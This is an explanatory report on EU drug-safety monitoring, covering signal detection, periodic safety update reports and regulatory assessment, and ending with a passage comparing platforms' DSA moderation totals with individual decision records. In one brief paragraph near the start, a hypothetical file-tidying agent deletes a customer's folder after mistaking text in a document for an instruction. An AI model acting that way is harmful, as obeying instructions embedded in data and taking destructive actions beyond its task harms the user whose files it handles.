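The Poisson test also explains why a single case can be convincing. If about two people in a million develop Stevens-Johnson syndrome each year, the expected number of cases in a one-year trial of 1,000 patients is 0.002. The chance of at least one case is also about 0.002, much lower than the chance of the six pump overdoses. But if 1% of the same patients would normally have a heart attack in a year, the expected number is ten, and one heart attack would not suggest that the drug was responsible.

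Evidence about the cause can matter more than rarity. According to Prometrika, a rare event may justify a report after a single case if it happens as the patient takes the drug, or happens again when the patient resumes it. Companies do not normally send prompt reports of deaths in a trial that measures deaths, but they must promptly report a death from a severe allergic reaction if there is evidence that the drug caused it. A company does not have to report a case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome if the patient turns out to have been taking the placebo.

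The same reasoning applies outside medicine. If a log shows that the file-tidying agent deleted a folder because it mistook a sentence in a customer's document for an instruction, engineers know from that one case that this can happen, and they need aggregate data only to find out how often.

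## Scheduling and writing a periodic report on a medicine

A company that finds a pattern in its reports must still decide what it means for people who take the medicine. In the EU, the company explains that decision in the periodic safety update report (PSUR), which has more detailed rules than almost any other periodic safety report.

### From lists of cases to benefits and risks

By the late 1980s, a company that sold one drug in many countries had to write separate periodic reports for several regulators, each with its own format and dates. In 1992 a working group of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), with members from regulators and drug companies, proposed a common report. The proposal, known as CIOMS II, tied the schedule to an "international birth date", the date of the drug's first approval in any country. ICH, a body in which regulators and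 industry agree on technical standards for medicines, built on the proposal in a 1996 guideline called E2C.

Reports under E2C consisted largely of lists of cases and contained fairly little about benefits. But a risk is hard to judge without knowing what the drug achieves. A reaction that kills one patient in 1,000 would rule out a headache tablet, but might be acceptable in a drug for an otherwise fatal cancer.

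This changed in 2012, when new EU safety legislation took effect in July and ICH finished a revised guideline, E2C(R2), in November. The guideline introduced the "periodic benefit-risk evaluation report". The European Medicines Agency (EMA) updated its guidance to match in December 2013, according to its *Guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Introductory cover note* (2025). EU law kept the old name, PSUR, for the new report, so PSURs from 2010 and 2020 are quite different documents.

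### When a report is due

By default, a company files a PSUR every six months from authorisation, even if it has not started selling the medicine. Once sales begin, it files every six months for the first two years, yearly for the next two, and every three years after that.

For most substances on sale in more than one EU country, a list of EU reference dates (the EURD list) overrides this schedule. It gives each substance a reporting interval, a submission date and a "data lock point", the date on which data collection closes. Every company that must file on the substance uses the same lock point, so regulators can compare reports on the same period. The European Medicines Agency updates the list every month, and changes normally become binding six months later. Regulators can also demand a PSUR at any time.

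If a yearly PSUR has a lock point of June 30, 2026, the company has 70 days, until September 8, to write and submit it. Important news that arrives between those dates goes into a separate section on late-breaking information.

The interval between reports depends mainly on how much regulators still have to learn. EMA's *Questions & Answers on Periodic Safety Update Report (PSUR) Single-Assessment (PSUSA)* (2026), a guide for the officials who assess PSURs, recommends six months for most new substances. For a vaccine in a mass campaign, companies may also have to send shorter safety summaries every month or two. Low use is a reason for a longer interval, even when regulators know little about the drug, because if only 50 people take it, six months will produce very little new data.

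Companies normally don't have to file PSURs on generics (copies of an existing medicine), homeopathic products, traditional herbal products or medicines approved on the basis of long-established use. A condition of the authorisation, the EURD list or a regulator's request can remove the exemption. EMA considers it justified to ask makers of generics for PSURs if the original product has left the market. If the original is still on the market, its manufacturer has to cover relevant reports about the generics in its own PSUR, although it may not know how many people take them.

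### Spreading out a thirteen-year backlog

When EMA created the EURD list in 2012, it gave 1,880 of the 3,349 entries an interval of 13 years, with a lock point in 2025. Most were old substances with no pressing safety problem. By February 2022, regulators still had 1,188 of the 1,880 to assess, and would have had to assess them all at about the same time.

A statistical tool published in 2024 proposes new intervals from safety data. To build it, EMA staff and their colleagues asked experts at national authorities to suggest intervals for 45 substances. They then fitted a model to the answers:

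ln(1 + interval in years) = a constant + a weighted sum of ln(1 + x)

ln is the natural logarithm, and x stands in turn for five measures: how long the substance has been on the EU market, recent signals that led to regulatory action, formal EU safety reviews, recent reports of suspected reactions, and recent reports of use during pregnancy. Time on the market had the most influence overall. One recent signal that led to regulatory action shortened the predicted interval by about five months.

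The developers tested the tool on another 118 substances. Representatives of 16 countries agreed unanimously with 79 of its proposals, and no more than two disagreed with any of the others. This is good evidence that the tool's proposals match expert judgement, but not that the intervals are short enough to catch problems in time. The tool also doesn't account for exposure, because EMA had estimates for only a few of the substances.

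For 77.4% of the 1,132 substances to which the developers applied it, the tool proposed an interval of nine or ten years. They also estimated how much extra work this would cause, starting from a typical 868 assessments a year:

| Target for assessments a year | When regulators would have reviewed every substance |
|---|---|
| 868 | Some still waiting in 2100 |
| 955 | 2059 |
| 1,000 | 2038 |

Regulators chose 1,000, an increase of 15%, although the total could reach 1,100 in some years. The estimate assumed that new substances joining the list would add little work. The new intervals are shorter than 13 years, but some substances that were due for review in 2025 may now wait until 2038. This delay is less alarming because regulators still receive individual reports about these substances and look for signals in the meantime.

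### Twenty sections

A PSUR has an executive summary and 20 numbered sections, always in the same order. If the company has nothing to put in a section, it has to state that.

| Sections | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Where the medicine has approval, safety action taken anywhere in the world, and changes to the company's own safety information |
| 5 | Estimated exposure and how people use the medicine |
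| 6 | Tables of adverse events and suspected reactions |
| 7 to 14 | Findings from trials, other studies, laboratory research and published articles, and late-breaking information |
| 15 and 16 | Signals, and an evaluation of old and new risks |
| 17 and 18 | Benefits, and whether they still outweigh the risks |
| 19 and 20 | Conclusions, proposed action and appendices |

One report normally covers all of a company's products that contain the same substance. The company must consider harm from every kind of use, including unapproved uses, but it weighs that harm against the benefits of the approved uses only.

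Suppose a company sells a daily tablet that prevents migraine, and its yearly PSUR covers July 2025 to June 2026. In its guideline, the European Medicines Agency asks for the number of patients if possible. If the company doesn't know that number, it can use measures such as days of treatment or prescriptions, or sales as a last resort. This company sold 21.9 million tablets during the year. Dividing by 365 gives 60,000 patient-years, if patients took every tablet sold.

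An exposure of 60,000 patient-years could mean 60,000 people who took a tablet all year or 240,000 who took it for three months each. If a reaction usually begins in the first fortnight of treatment, the second group contains four times as many people at risk of it. EMA therefore prefers to have the number of patients as well as the length of treatment.

The tables in section 6 count reactions under standard terms from MedDRA, an international medical dictionary. For medicines on sale, they show the new data (the interval) beside everything since the first approval (the cumulative total). Here is one line from the company's table, with exposure and rates added:

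| | Before July 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of double vision | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Patient-years | 40,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Reports per 100,000 patient-years | 7.5 | 15 | 12 |

The reporting rate has doubled, perhaps because the tablet causes double vision, or perhaps because the company gained many new patients, who are the most likely to have early side effects. EMA does not want companies to include analysis of the figures in section 6 itself, and it warns assessors in its guide against using the tables to look for signals, because the tables lack case details.

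A separate table covers serious adverse events in clinical trials, whether or not anyone attributed them to the drug. Judging the cause of each event is less useful in trials because they have comparison groups.

### Twelve reports of double vision

The company would have learned of the problem long before it wrote the PSUR. In October 2025, a woman taking the tablet sees double, falls on the stairs and spends two nights in hospital. The hospital stay makes the reaction serious, so the company has 15 days to send a single report to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected reactions. Over the following months it hears of eight more patients who saw double but came to no serious harm, and it has 90 days to report each case that occurred in the EU. A single report needs at least an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected reaction and the name of the medicine.

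In February, a disproportionality analysis shows that double vision accounts for an unusually large share of the reports about this tablet. The company opens a signal and reviews all 12 cases since launch. Two lack basic details, and one patient has multiple sclerosis, which can cause double vision. In the other nine, double vision began within two weeks of the first tablet or a higher dose. Seven of the nine stopped taking the tablet and recovered within days. The double vision came back when one of the seven took it again.

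According to EMA's *Explanatory Note to GVP Module VII* (2026), a supplement to the PSUR guideline, the company can't reject the case just because one doctor blamed tiredness. It should also search EudraVigilance for cases it has not received itself.

The company concludes that the tablet causes double vision, which makes double vision an "identified risk". The timing and the patient who tried the tablet again support this conclusion much better than the doubled reporting rate does. A "potential risk" is one where there is reason to suspect the medicine but not enough evidence to be sure. If the evidence had pointed away from the tablet, the company could have refuted the signal and stopped following it in future PSURs, as long as regulators agreed. If the evidence had been too weak to decide, the signal would have stayed open.

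The company finishes its review in May, so section 15 lists the signal as closed and section 16 explains the evidence. Section 18 compares the risk with the benefits. The double vision went away when patients stopped the treatment, and the tablet still prevents migraines, so the company considers that the benefits outweigh the risk. In section 19, the company proposes adding double vision to the listed side effects and warning patients not to drive if they have it. An appendix for EU regulators contains the proposed wording.

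This method would work badly for cancer or dementia, which can take years to appear and have many other possible causes. For these, EMA's guide suggests relying on studies that compare people who took the medicine with similar people who did not.

The company must not save urgent findings for the PSUR. If it had learned in January that several patients had permanently lost their sight, it would have had to notify regulators within three working days of recognising that the issue could need prompt action to protect the public. The PSUR would still describe what happened eight months later.

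### How the American report differs

The FDA has its own periodic adverse drug experience report, which is closer to the old case lists:

| | EU PSUR | US periodic report |
|---|---|---|
| Usual schedule | Set for each substance by the EURD list | Every quarter for three years after approval, then yearly |
| Time to submit | 70 or 90 days | 30 days for a quarterly report, 60 for a yearly one |
| Individual cases | Only where the analysis needs them | A single report for each case not already sent urgently |
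| Foreign cases | Included | Mostly only those already sent urgently |
| Exposure | Required | Not required |
| Evaluation of benefits | Required | Not required |
| Generics | Usually exempt | Included |

American companies also have 15 days to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected. The periodic report analyses these cases and describes any action the company has taken, such as changing the label. Companies submit the remaining cases, including most minor ones, as individual reports by the periodic report's deadline, so the American periodic report is partly a batch of individual reports.

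For the migraine tablet, the FDA might receive an analysis within weeks of the first few American cases, while EU regulators would wait for the yearly PSUR. But the FDA's analysis would lack the minor cases from other countries and the figure of 100,000 patient-years needed to put the 12 reports in proportion. Companies do send the FDA distribution figures, but in a separate annual report. Companies can also ask for a waiver to submit the ICH report instead, so those that already write one for Europe don't have to do the work twice.

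### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) changed the contents of the PSUR and the data behind it. PSURs already had to assess whether measures to reduce a risk were working. Since February 12, 2026, they must also report whether and how the company has carried out those measures. If the company promised to send doctors a checklist about double vision and the number of cases did not fall, regulators need to know whether the checklist did not work or never reached the doctors.

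Since August 2025, all companies with medicines authorised in the EU have had to monitor EudraVigilance. Before that, a pilot that began in 2018 required this only of companies with substances on a short list. According to an EMA presentation, the change also ended the separate form that companies in the pilot used to notify regulators of a signal. Companies will therefore normally report a non-urgent signal to regulators in a PSUR or an application to change the product information.

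EMA's main PSUR guideline still dated from 2013 when these changes took effect. In *Update on the EU-Good Pharmacovigilance Practices (EU-GVP)*, a presentation from November 2025, Bahri listed an addendum on the new risk-reduction updates for the second quarter of 2026. Meanwhile, the explanatory note, which began as EMA's *Explanatory Note to GVP Module VII* (2017), fills some of the gaps. In its fourth revision, from April 2026, EMA added the new duties and asked companies to limit personal details about patients to what the analysis needs. The note also corrects the guideline in places. For example, the guideline says the PSUR and the medicine's risk management plan should list the same important risks, but EMA dropped that requirement in 2017.

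### Common faults

Much of a PSUR stays the same from one period to the next, so writers start from the previous one. An old sentence such as "no new information on eye disorders" can then remain in a report whose tables show nine new cases of double vision. EMA also asks companies not to repeat material in the sections on signals and risks, and to leave out new evidence of benefit that only confirms what was already known. If nothing important has changed, one sentence is enough.

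Unexplained changes in exposure figures can hide a problem. The migraine company reported a cumulative 40,000 patient-years in its last PSUR and 60,000 for the new period, so the new cumulative total should be 100,000. If the new report gives 160,000, the company may have switched from patient-years to patients, or found sales that it had missed. The rate of double vision would then seem to be 7.5 per 100,000 instead of 12, even though the tablet had not changed. EMA requires companies to explain such differences and, after a change of method, to give the results of both methods.

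The text and the tables can also disagree. For example, the text might discuss 12 cases of double vision while the table lists 19. Some difference is normal, because the evaluation may have ended before the lock point and companies often correct or merge reports. But if the other seven patients kept taking the tablet and recovered anyway, the evidence that it causes double vision would be weaker. EMA expects an explanation when the difference is large enough to change the conclusion.

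A search can miss cases because doctors use different names for closely related conditions. EMA gives the example of Still's disease and juvenile idiopathic arthritis. A company that searches for only one of these terms may truthfully report finding very few cases, so it needs to state which terms it used.

Other conclusions fail because the company doesn't explain them. Some companies have mentioned deaths in their evaluation of a signal without discussing them, which led regulators to ask a series of questions. A phrase such as "interruption of the placing on the market" is also unhelpful unless the report explains why sales stopped.

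Assessors can spot most of these faults by reading the report closely and comparing it with the previous one, but missing cases are harder to find. Under EMA's guide, inspectors are responsible for checking the integrity of the company's database, and assessors are not expected to check the company's counts against EudraVigilance, partly because the databases differ for legitimate reasons. If a company loses a case before it compiles the tables, the case will be missing from both the tables and the text, so comparing the two will not reveal the error.

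## What regulators do after reading periodic reports on medicines

When several medicines contain the same active substance, EU regulators normally assess all their PSURs together in a procedure called a PSUR single assessment (PSUSA). The EU's medicines safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), then recommends whether to maintain, vary, suspend or revoke the medicines' authorisations.

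### Four months of assessment

A PRAC member, called the rapporteur, leads the assessment if the European Commission has authorised at least one of the medicines for the whole EU. If national authorities authorised all of them, one country leads. The rapporteur or lead country has 60 days to write a preliminary report, and the companies and other countries then have 30 days to comment. The rapporteur or lead country has another 15 days to revise the report before PRAC adopts a recommendation at its next meeting.

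The lead can ask the companies for more analysis, either within the 30 days or in the next PSUR. EMA's guide for assessors, *Questions & Answers on Periodic Safety Update Report (PSUR) Single-Assessment (PSUSA)* (2026), advises raising with PRAC any serious doubts about a medicine as early as the preliminary report. The lead should also consider whether the question needs outside experts or a different procedure, such as a referral (a full EU review of a medicine). EMA does not expect the lead to search the medical literature routinely, so the assessment depends heavily on what the companies choose to include.

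Suppose a second company sells the substance in the invented migraine tablet as a nasal spray. The tablet's maker has nine convincing cases of double vision. The spray's maker has three and concludes in its own PSUR that they are too few to justify a warning. The lead assessor has all 12 and proposes the same warning for both products. The spray's maker could object that the spray puts much less of the substance into the blood, but its objection would be weak if it argued only that most of the reports concerned another company's product.

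If this assessment began on October 1, 2026, the lead would finish the revised report in mid-January and PRAC would probably vote by early February, about a year after the tablet's maker first noticed the signal in its data. The company could have applied to change the product information in May, as soon as it finished its review.

### Who makes the outcome binding

PRAC's recommendation is not a legal decision. If PRAC recommends maintenance, the authorisations continue unchanged and the procedure ends. A variation changes the terms of an authorisation, usually by adding a side effect or warning to the product information. A suspension stops sales until the company meets certain conditions, and a revocation ends the authorisation. These three outcomes need a further step:

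| Medicines assessed | Who considers PRAC's recommendation | Who makes the outcome binding |
|---|---|---|
| At least one authorised for the whole EU | EMA's main committee for human medicines, the CHMP | The European Commission |
| Only nationally authorised medicines | The CMDh, a group of national authorities, which agrees unanimously | Each national authority, on the agreed timetable |
| Only nationally authorised medicines | The CMDh, which reaches only a majority position | The European Commission |

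A PSUSA can change only the products it covers. If the assessors found that the migraine tablet made a blood thinner dangerously strong, they could add a warning to the tablet but not to the blood thinner. For a nationally authorised blood thinner, the CMDh would publish the finding in its minutes and leave the manufacturers to act on it. A company that does not read the minutes could easily miss the finding.

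### How much evidence a change needs

In its guide, EMA tells assessors that the more patients have taken a medicine, the more evidence they generally need to change its product information. If 50 million people take a tablet, some of them will develop double vision by coincidence, so a few reports are very weak evidence that the tablet causes it. But EMA accepts that one well-documented case may be enough at any stage of a medicine's life if the medicine definitely caused the reaction.

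The report of the woman who fell down the stairs would not have met that standard, because she might have had double vision for another reason. The report of the patient whose double vision came back with the next tablet might have justified a warning by itself, if the doctor had ruled out other causes. But that report alone would not have shown that the problem usually starts within two weeks, or that most patients recover within days of stopping the medicine, both of which help a doctor decide what to tell a patient.

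Other risks cannot be confirmed from a single report. In June 2025 PRAC concluded that semaglutide, the substance in Ozempic and Wegovy, can very rarely cause NAION, a loss of blood supply to the optic nerve that can damage sight. Several studies comparing large groups of people suggested that semaglutide roughly doubles the risk for adults with type 2 diabetes, adding about one case per 10,000 patient-years. A doctor with 200 patients on the drug would see about one extra case every 50 years and could not distinguish it from the cases that happen anyway. Besides these studies, PRAC considered clinical trials and individual reports. Studies published by academic researchers prompted the review, so this risk was not first identified in a PSUR.

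### Nine hundred recommendations a year

EMA's *Key figures in 2025* gives five years of totals for PRAC's assessments of PSURs:

| Medicines assessed | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised for the whole EU only | 575 | 542 | 570 | 618 | 604 |
| Both kinds | 49 | 46 | 37 | 51 | 45 |
| Nationally authorised only | 287 | 272 | 239 | 244 | 257 |
| Total | 911 | 860 | 846 | 913 | 906 |

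PRAC handles dozens of PSURs at every meeting. It made 69 recommendations in December 2025 and 81 in July 2026, according to EMA's *PRAC meeting statistics* (2025, 2026). A meeting usually lasts four days and covers much else, so the committee can discuss only a few PSURs at length. For the rest, it relies heavily on the lead assessor's judgement.

The total for 2025 was well below the 1,000 a year that regulators accepted when they shortened the 13-year intervals for old substances. EMA (2024) recorded that the last of the new intervals would enter the EURD list at its next update, so much of the extra work may still be to come. Companies at the same meeting said the effect on their workload was already large.

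The annual totals do not show how many assessments led to a change. For nationally authorised medicines, anyone can look up individual outcomes and filter them by type on a search page described in Wired-Gov's *Simpler way to access outcomes for nationally authorised medicines*, but many records contain very little. EMA's *PSUSA/00010271/202307*, for example, gives the outcome as "Maintenance" without any reasons. When an assessment leads to a variation, regulators publish the new wording and a short scientific justification, but they usually do not explain why they decided against adding a warning.

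### What happened after 70 PSURs

Dutch researchers with access to confidential regulatory files have studied the outcomes of PSURs on biological medicines, such as antibodies and hormones made with biotechnology. For each medicine authorised for the whole EU, they took the first PSUR submitted between July 2008 and June 2010, which gave them 70 reports. They then read the regulators' assessments and recorded what each one required:

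| Result of the assessment | PSURs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one possible risk to follow up | 58 | 83% |
| Missing data, poor quality or a change in how to present the risks | 46 | 66% |
| A change to the product information | 26 | 37% |
| No follow-up of any kind | 5 | 7% |

The abstract gives the first figure as 57, but the results section gives 58, which is the one that matches 83% of 70. Excluding two products that were already suspended, none of the assessments concluded that a medicine's benefits no longer outweighed its risks.

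Only 15% of the PSURs on medicines more than ten years old led to a change in product information, compared with 46% for newer ones. This supports longer intervals between reports for older medicines, but the percentages imply three changes among 20 older products and 23 among 50 newer ones. Two or three more changes among the older products would have narrowed the gap considerably.

For 45 of the medicines, the researchers could also compare one PSUR with the next. Assessors had raised 106 new possible risks in the first report. By the next one, seven had led to a change in product information, 55 still needed follow-up, and 11 had disappeared from the record with no explanation the researchers could find. The low number of changes might mean that regulators ask about too many weak signals, but the study was too short to rule out that some risks may have needed more than one reporting period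 to confirm.

These medicines aren't typical, and the study predates the 2012 reform of PSURs. More seriously, the researchers did not separate changes proposed by companies from those demanded by regulators. If a company had already found a risk and included the new wording in its PSUR, the researchers would still have counted the change as a result of the assessment.

### Who found the risk first?

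A change after a PSUR does not prove that anyone found the risk through the PSUR. The maker of the migraine tablet, for example, had found and confirmed the risk months before submitting the PSUR.

The same thing can happen with real signals. PRAC assessed 60 in 2025, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026):

| Position at the end of 2025 | Signals |
|---|---|
| Change to the product information | 26 |
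| Routine monitoring, including in PSURs | 12 |
| Further assessment as a separate signal | 13 |
| Further assessment in a PSUR or PSUSA | 8 |
| Referral | 1 |

One of the eight signals that moved to a PSUR was a possible link between amlodipine, a common drug for high blood pressure, and a form of lupus that affects the skin. If the next assessment leads to a warning, the warning will come from a PSUR procedure, even though regulators identified the signal before that procedure began.

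EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025. They found 68% by screening EudraVigilance and 27% in scientific literature, and 4% came from regulators outside the EU. They closed 894 of the 1,201 and sent 33 to PRAC. The other 27 signals that PRAC assessed came from national authorities.

PSURs may reveal new risks even though they do not appear among the sources in these percentages. EMA was counting signals from its own screening and from other regulators. If an assessor finds a new risk while reading a PSUR, PRAC can deal with it in the PSUR procedure, and it need not appear in the signal statistics.

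EMA reports that new safety data led to updated product information for 432 medicines in 2025. The 26 signals that resulted in a change covered only about 35 substances or combinations. Some substances are in several medicines, but most of the 432 updates very probably came through routes other than the signal procedure, such as PSURs and companies' own applications. EMA does not say how many came from each route.

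Companies' trials of new uses are another important source of information on risks. *Comprehensive evaluation of post-approval regulatory actions during the drug lifecycle* (2021) followed 40 medicines for about ten years after approval and counted 361 updates to sections of their product information. In 27 procedures, a company submitted study results to support a new use or a change in how patients take the medicine, and regulators also changed the information on risks. No regulator suspended or revoked any of the 40 authorisations for safety reasons, so a study of suspensions alone would have missed these updates.

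The most direct evidence in favour of PSURs dates back to 2010, when Alvarez and colleagues traced a selection of side effects to their source and found that 64% were first identified in PSURs. EMA cites the same study as evidence that statistical screening of large databases finds safety problems in good time. Both conclusions can be correct, since PSURs may have been the usual way to find risks before screening became routine, and screening might now find many of those risks first.

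### Are PSURs still worth the work?

In 2025 EMA's software produced 14,555 screening reports on 2,799 substances, and more than half of these were monthly. A PSUR on an old substance may come only once in ten years. If a new reaction causes an unusual number of case reports, regulators should therefore almost always notice it through screening first. Critics can reasonably ask why companies should also write long reports about the same cases.

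The best evidence for this criticism comes from the United States. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to analyse the adverse event reports on each new product 18 months after approval, or after 10,000 patients had used it, whichever came later. In *Assessment of the impact of scheduled postmarketing safety summary analyses*, Sekine, Pinnow and colleagues (2016) found that 300 of 458 newly approved products had reached this stage. For 11 of them, the scheduled analysis had revealed a new signal that led to a change in the product information. Fewer than 2% of 713 safety-related changes came from these analyses, and Congress dropped the requirement later in 2016.

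The result is a strong argument against having the same people review the same reports twice. It is weaker evidence against PSURs, because the FDA's staff wrote these summaries themselves from data they were already monitoring. A PSUR also contains the company's trial results, its estimate of exposure and its evaluation of benefits, which regulators cannot get by screening case reports. Screening is particularly poor at detecting a small increase in a common illness, because doctors may never suspect the drug.

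EMA responds to the critics that the two methods serve different purposes, and its annual report describes screening as a complement to the regular re-evaluation of benefits and risks. Screening can show that reports of double vision are unusually common with a migraine tablet, but someone still has to decide whether the tablet is worth the risk. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* also supports combining sources. It found that regulators were more likely to change the product information when several types of source supported a signal. A PSUR brings those sources together, though regulators could instead request such a review only when they have a signal to investigate.

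PSURs have also become a more important way for companies to report signals since regulators ended the pilot scheme for separate notifications. Companies sent 61 notifications between February 2018 and December 2025, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed only one. According to EMA (2025), most of the notifications were outside the pilot's scope, so the low number confirmed was mainly a failure of the scheme rather than of company screening. EMA's own screening produced 33 of the signals that PRAC assessed in 2025 alone.

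Industry has mixed views. Trade bodies told EMA at a 2022 meeting that PSUR procedures for nationally authorised medicines had generally delivered safety updates on time. Makers of generics now want regulators to pool more data across companies. Their trade body, Medicines for Europe, complains in *Signal detection and related safety label updates for generics in the EU* (2026) that one company rarely has enough evidence to justify a new warning.

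Its main example concerns NSAIDs, a group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. From 2020, several generics makers applied to add a warning that taking these drugs from the 20th week of pregnancy could leave too little fluid around the baby. Many national authorities rejected the applications because they considered the evidence insufficient, and nearly two years passed before regulators reviewed the whole group and agreed on a common text. The trade body has an interest in blaming regulators for the delay, but the example shows the value of combining evidence. It also shows a limit of the PSUSA, since an assessment of ibuprofen alone could not have added the warning to the other NSAIDs. Medicines for Europe wants companies to be able to send such signals to PRAC, which could request data from all the manufacturers and examine the data in the next PSUSA or a separate review.

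There is a good case for evaluating benefits and risks on a schedule, because otherwise nobody may do so until a signal is strong enough to attract attention. The case for frequent PSURs on old medicines is much weaker. Regulators could now test whether these reports are needed, using the roughly 1,000 substances whose assessments they postponed in 2012. For each new warning that follows one of these PSURs, they could record who first noticed the risk, when, and from what evidence. If screening or published studies had already revealed nearly all the risks, regulators could safely lengthen the intervals again, but if the PSURs reveal serious risks that everyone had missed for a decade, the intervals were too long.

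## Checking content-moderation totals against individual decisions

Officials who assess a PSUR see the company's tables but don't normally check the totals against individual cases. In the EU, anyone can try this check on a large online platform, because platforms publish both totals of the posts and accounts they restrict and records of individual decisions. The totals often don't match the records. For some platforms, the records for the second half of 2025 covered fewer than one in 20 of the decisions in the main total.

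### Totals, records and audits

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers content moderation, which includes removing or hiding posts and suspending accounts. It requires three kinds of document that a reader can compare:

| Document | Contents | Who provides it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report (Articles 15, 24 and 42) | Totals for a whole period | Online services every year, very large platforms and search engines every six months |
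| Statement of reasons (Articles 17 and 24(5)) | One decision to restrict content or an account | Online platforms, "without undue delay" |
| Independent audit (Article 37) | An outside firm's opinion on whether the company meets its obligations | Very large platforms and search engines, every year |

A service counts as very large if at least 45 million people in the EU use it each month. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission added ChatGPT (as a search engine), Reddit and Roblox to the list in August 2026. The stricter rules apply four months after a service joins the list, so these three should have to comply from around the end of the year.

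When a platform removes a video, it must tell the user which law or rule the video broke, whether a complaint led to the decision, and whether software found the video or decided to remove it. The platform also sends this statement of reasons, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. The database doesn't contain the video, so readers can count and sort the removals but cannot judge whether any of them was correct.

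Companies used to choose their own formats for transparency reports. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template, which very large services first used for July to December 2025. They must publish each report within two months of the end of the half-year, so the first were due by the end of February 2026. Other services report once a year, and their first full year under the template is 2026.

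The template is a machine-readable file with fields for the number of decisions in each category, how many were automated, and how many appeals users made. It separates notices of illegal content submitted by the general public from those submitted by "trusted flaggers", expert organisations that national authorities have approved. Very large platforms must also report how many users they have in each country, the languages their moderators speak, and the accuracy of their automated systems in each of the EU's 24 official languages. The categories now match those in the database. This makes large-scale consistency checks possible, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

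Auditors have access to the company's internal data, so they can look for decisions that a platform left out of both its report and the database. People without that access can't detect these omissions. But the company chooses and pays its auditor, and the results are hard to read. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the latest audits and risk assessments as long and legalistic. Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, has built a public library that lets an AI assistant search the documents and cite the relevant pages.

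### How Facebook counted too few complaints

Transparency reports began as a voluntary practice. Google started publishing figures on government requests around 2010, and Twitter followed in 2012 (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, *Automated Transparency*, 2024). In 2018 a group of campaigners and academics published the Santa Clara Principles. These also asked companies to disclose how many posts they removed and accounts they suspended, and to give users reasons and a way to appeal, but companies could still choose what to leave out.

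From January 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social networks to publish a report every six months on how they handled complaints about illegal content. Facebook's first report covered complaints about 1,704 items, while YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000.

Facebook users could flag a post with the ordinary reporting tool or fill in a separate form for complaints under NetzDG, which was harder to find. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook hit with fine for under-reporting illegal content complaints in Germany* (2019) explains that Facebook counted only the complaints made through the NetzDG form. If someone used the ordinary tool to flag a Nazi slogan, which is usually illegal in Germany, the total would not have included that complaint. Facebook may have counted the forms accurately, but the total was a very poor measure of how many complaints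 it received about illegal content.

In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for the incomplete report. The office also objected to gaps in the information about reviewers' training and language skills, according to *Germany fines Facebook $2.3 million under hate speech law* (2019). Facebook said it would contest the decision. By the end of May 2020 the office had opened about 1,440 cases under the law and imposed one fine, which was still not final, according to its figures published by the Bundestag.

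The same problem could arise under the DSA, which also distinguishes notices of illegal content from complaints that a post breaks a platform's rules. In the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA*, Meta promises to make it easier to report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram, and that change alone could raise the number of notices.

### What the early records contained

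Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, examined all 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days and compared them with the platforms' transparency reports. The records and reports covered periods that only partly overlapped, so the comparison works better for percentages than for totals.

The worst mismatches concerned automation. X, formerly Twitter, said in its report that software carried out 36.5% of its actions on content and 74.3% of its actions on accounts. In the database, X marked every decision as manual, even though it also recorded every decision as made on the day the content appeared. TikTok reported that 45% of its removals were automated, but the database figure was 95%. Facebook and Instagram reported removing well over 90% of offending content automatically, but classed none of their decisions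 in the database as fully automated.

Meta, which owns both, says that human reviewers check the accuracy of its automated systems. This may be why it chose the "partially automated" label. The researchers reasonably disagreed, because a person who later checks a sample of decisions has not taken part in each one.

X also reported 2.05 million actions over 54 days but sent only 466,400 records in 100 days. But about 1.89 million of the reported actions were against accounts for spam and manipulation, and the DSA does not require a statement of reasons for deceptive bulk advertising. If most of those accounts fell under this exemption, X may have sent enough records. The exemption cannot explain, however, why X labelled 99.8% of its records as "synthetic media" when its report listed violent speech and abuse as the most common problems with content.

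Snapchat mistakenly attributed hundreds of decisions to trusted flaggers before authorities had approved any. The company already had its own programme with the same name and had probably confused the two.

Kaushal and colleagues studied a shorter period, ten days in November 2023, but included shops, app stores and other very large platforms. The 131 million records they examined were often too vague to be useful. Google Shopping used the same standard text to describe the facts behind 99.5% of its decisions, and Instagram and Facebook used only two sentences between them. Platforms can fill in every compulsory field this way without telling a user or researcher what was wrong with a particular post.

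### The first harmonised reports

The common template removed one excuse for mismatches, since the reports and database now cover the same periods and use the same categories. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the first harmonised reports with 630 million records from the same eight platforms. The table shows decisions that platforms made on their own initiative because something broke their rules, which account for most moderation:

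| Platform | Decisions in the report | Records in the database | Records per 100 reported decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.81 million | 183.87 million | 107 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.25 million | 48.98 million | 102 |
| Instagram | 55.92 million | 53.09 million | 95 |
| Pinterest | 184.34 million | 168.57 million | 91 |
| TikTok | 258.69 million | 169.18 million | 65 |
| LinkedIn | 4.01 million | 0.15 million | 4 |
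| Snapchat | 19.79 million | 0.69 million | 3 |
| YouTube, other content | 29.95 million | 0.17 million | 0.6 |
| X | 20.87 million | None | 0 |

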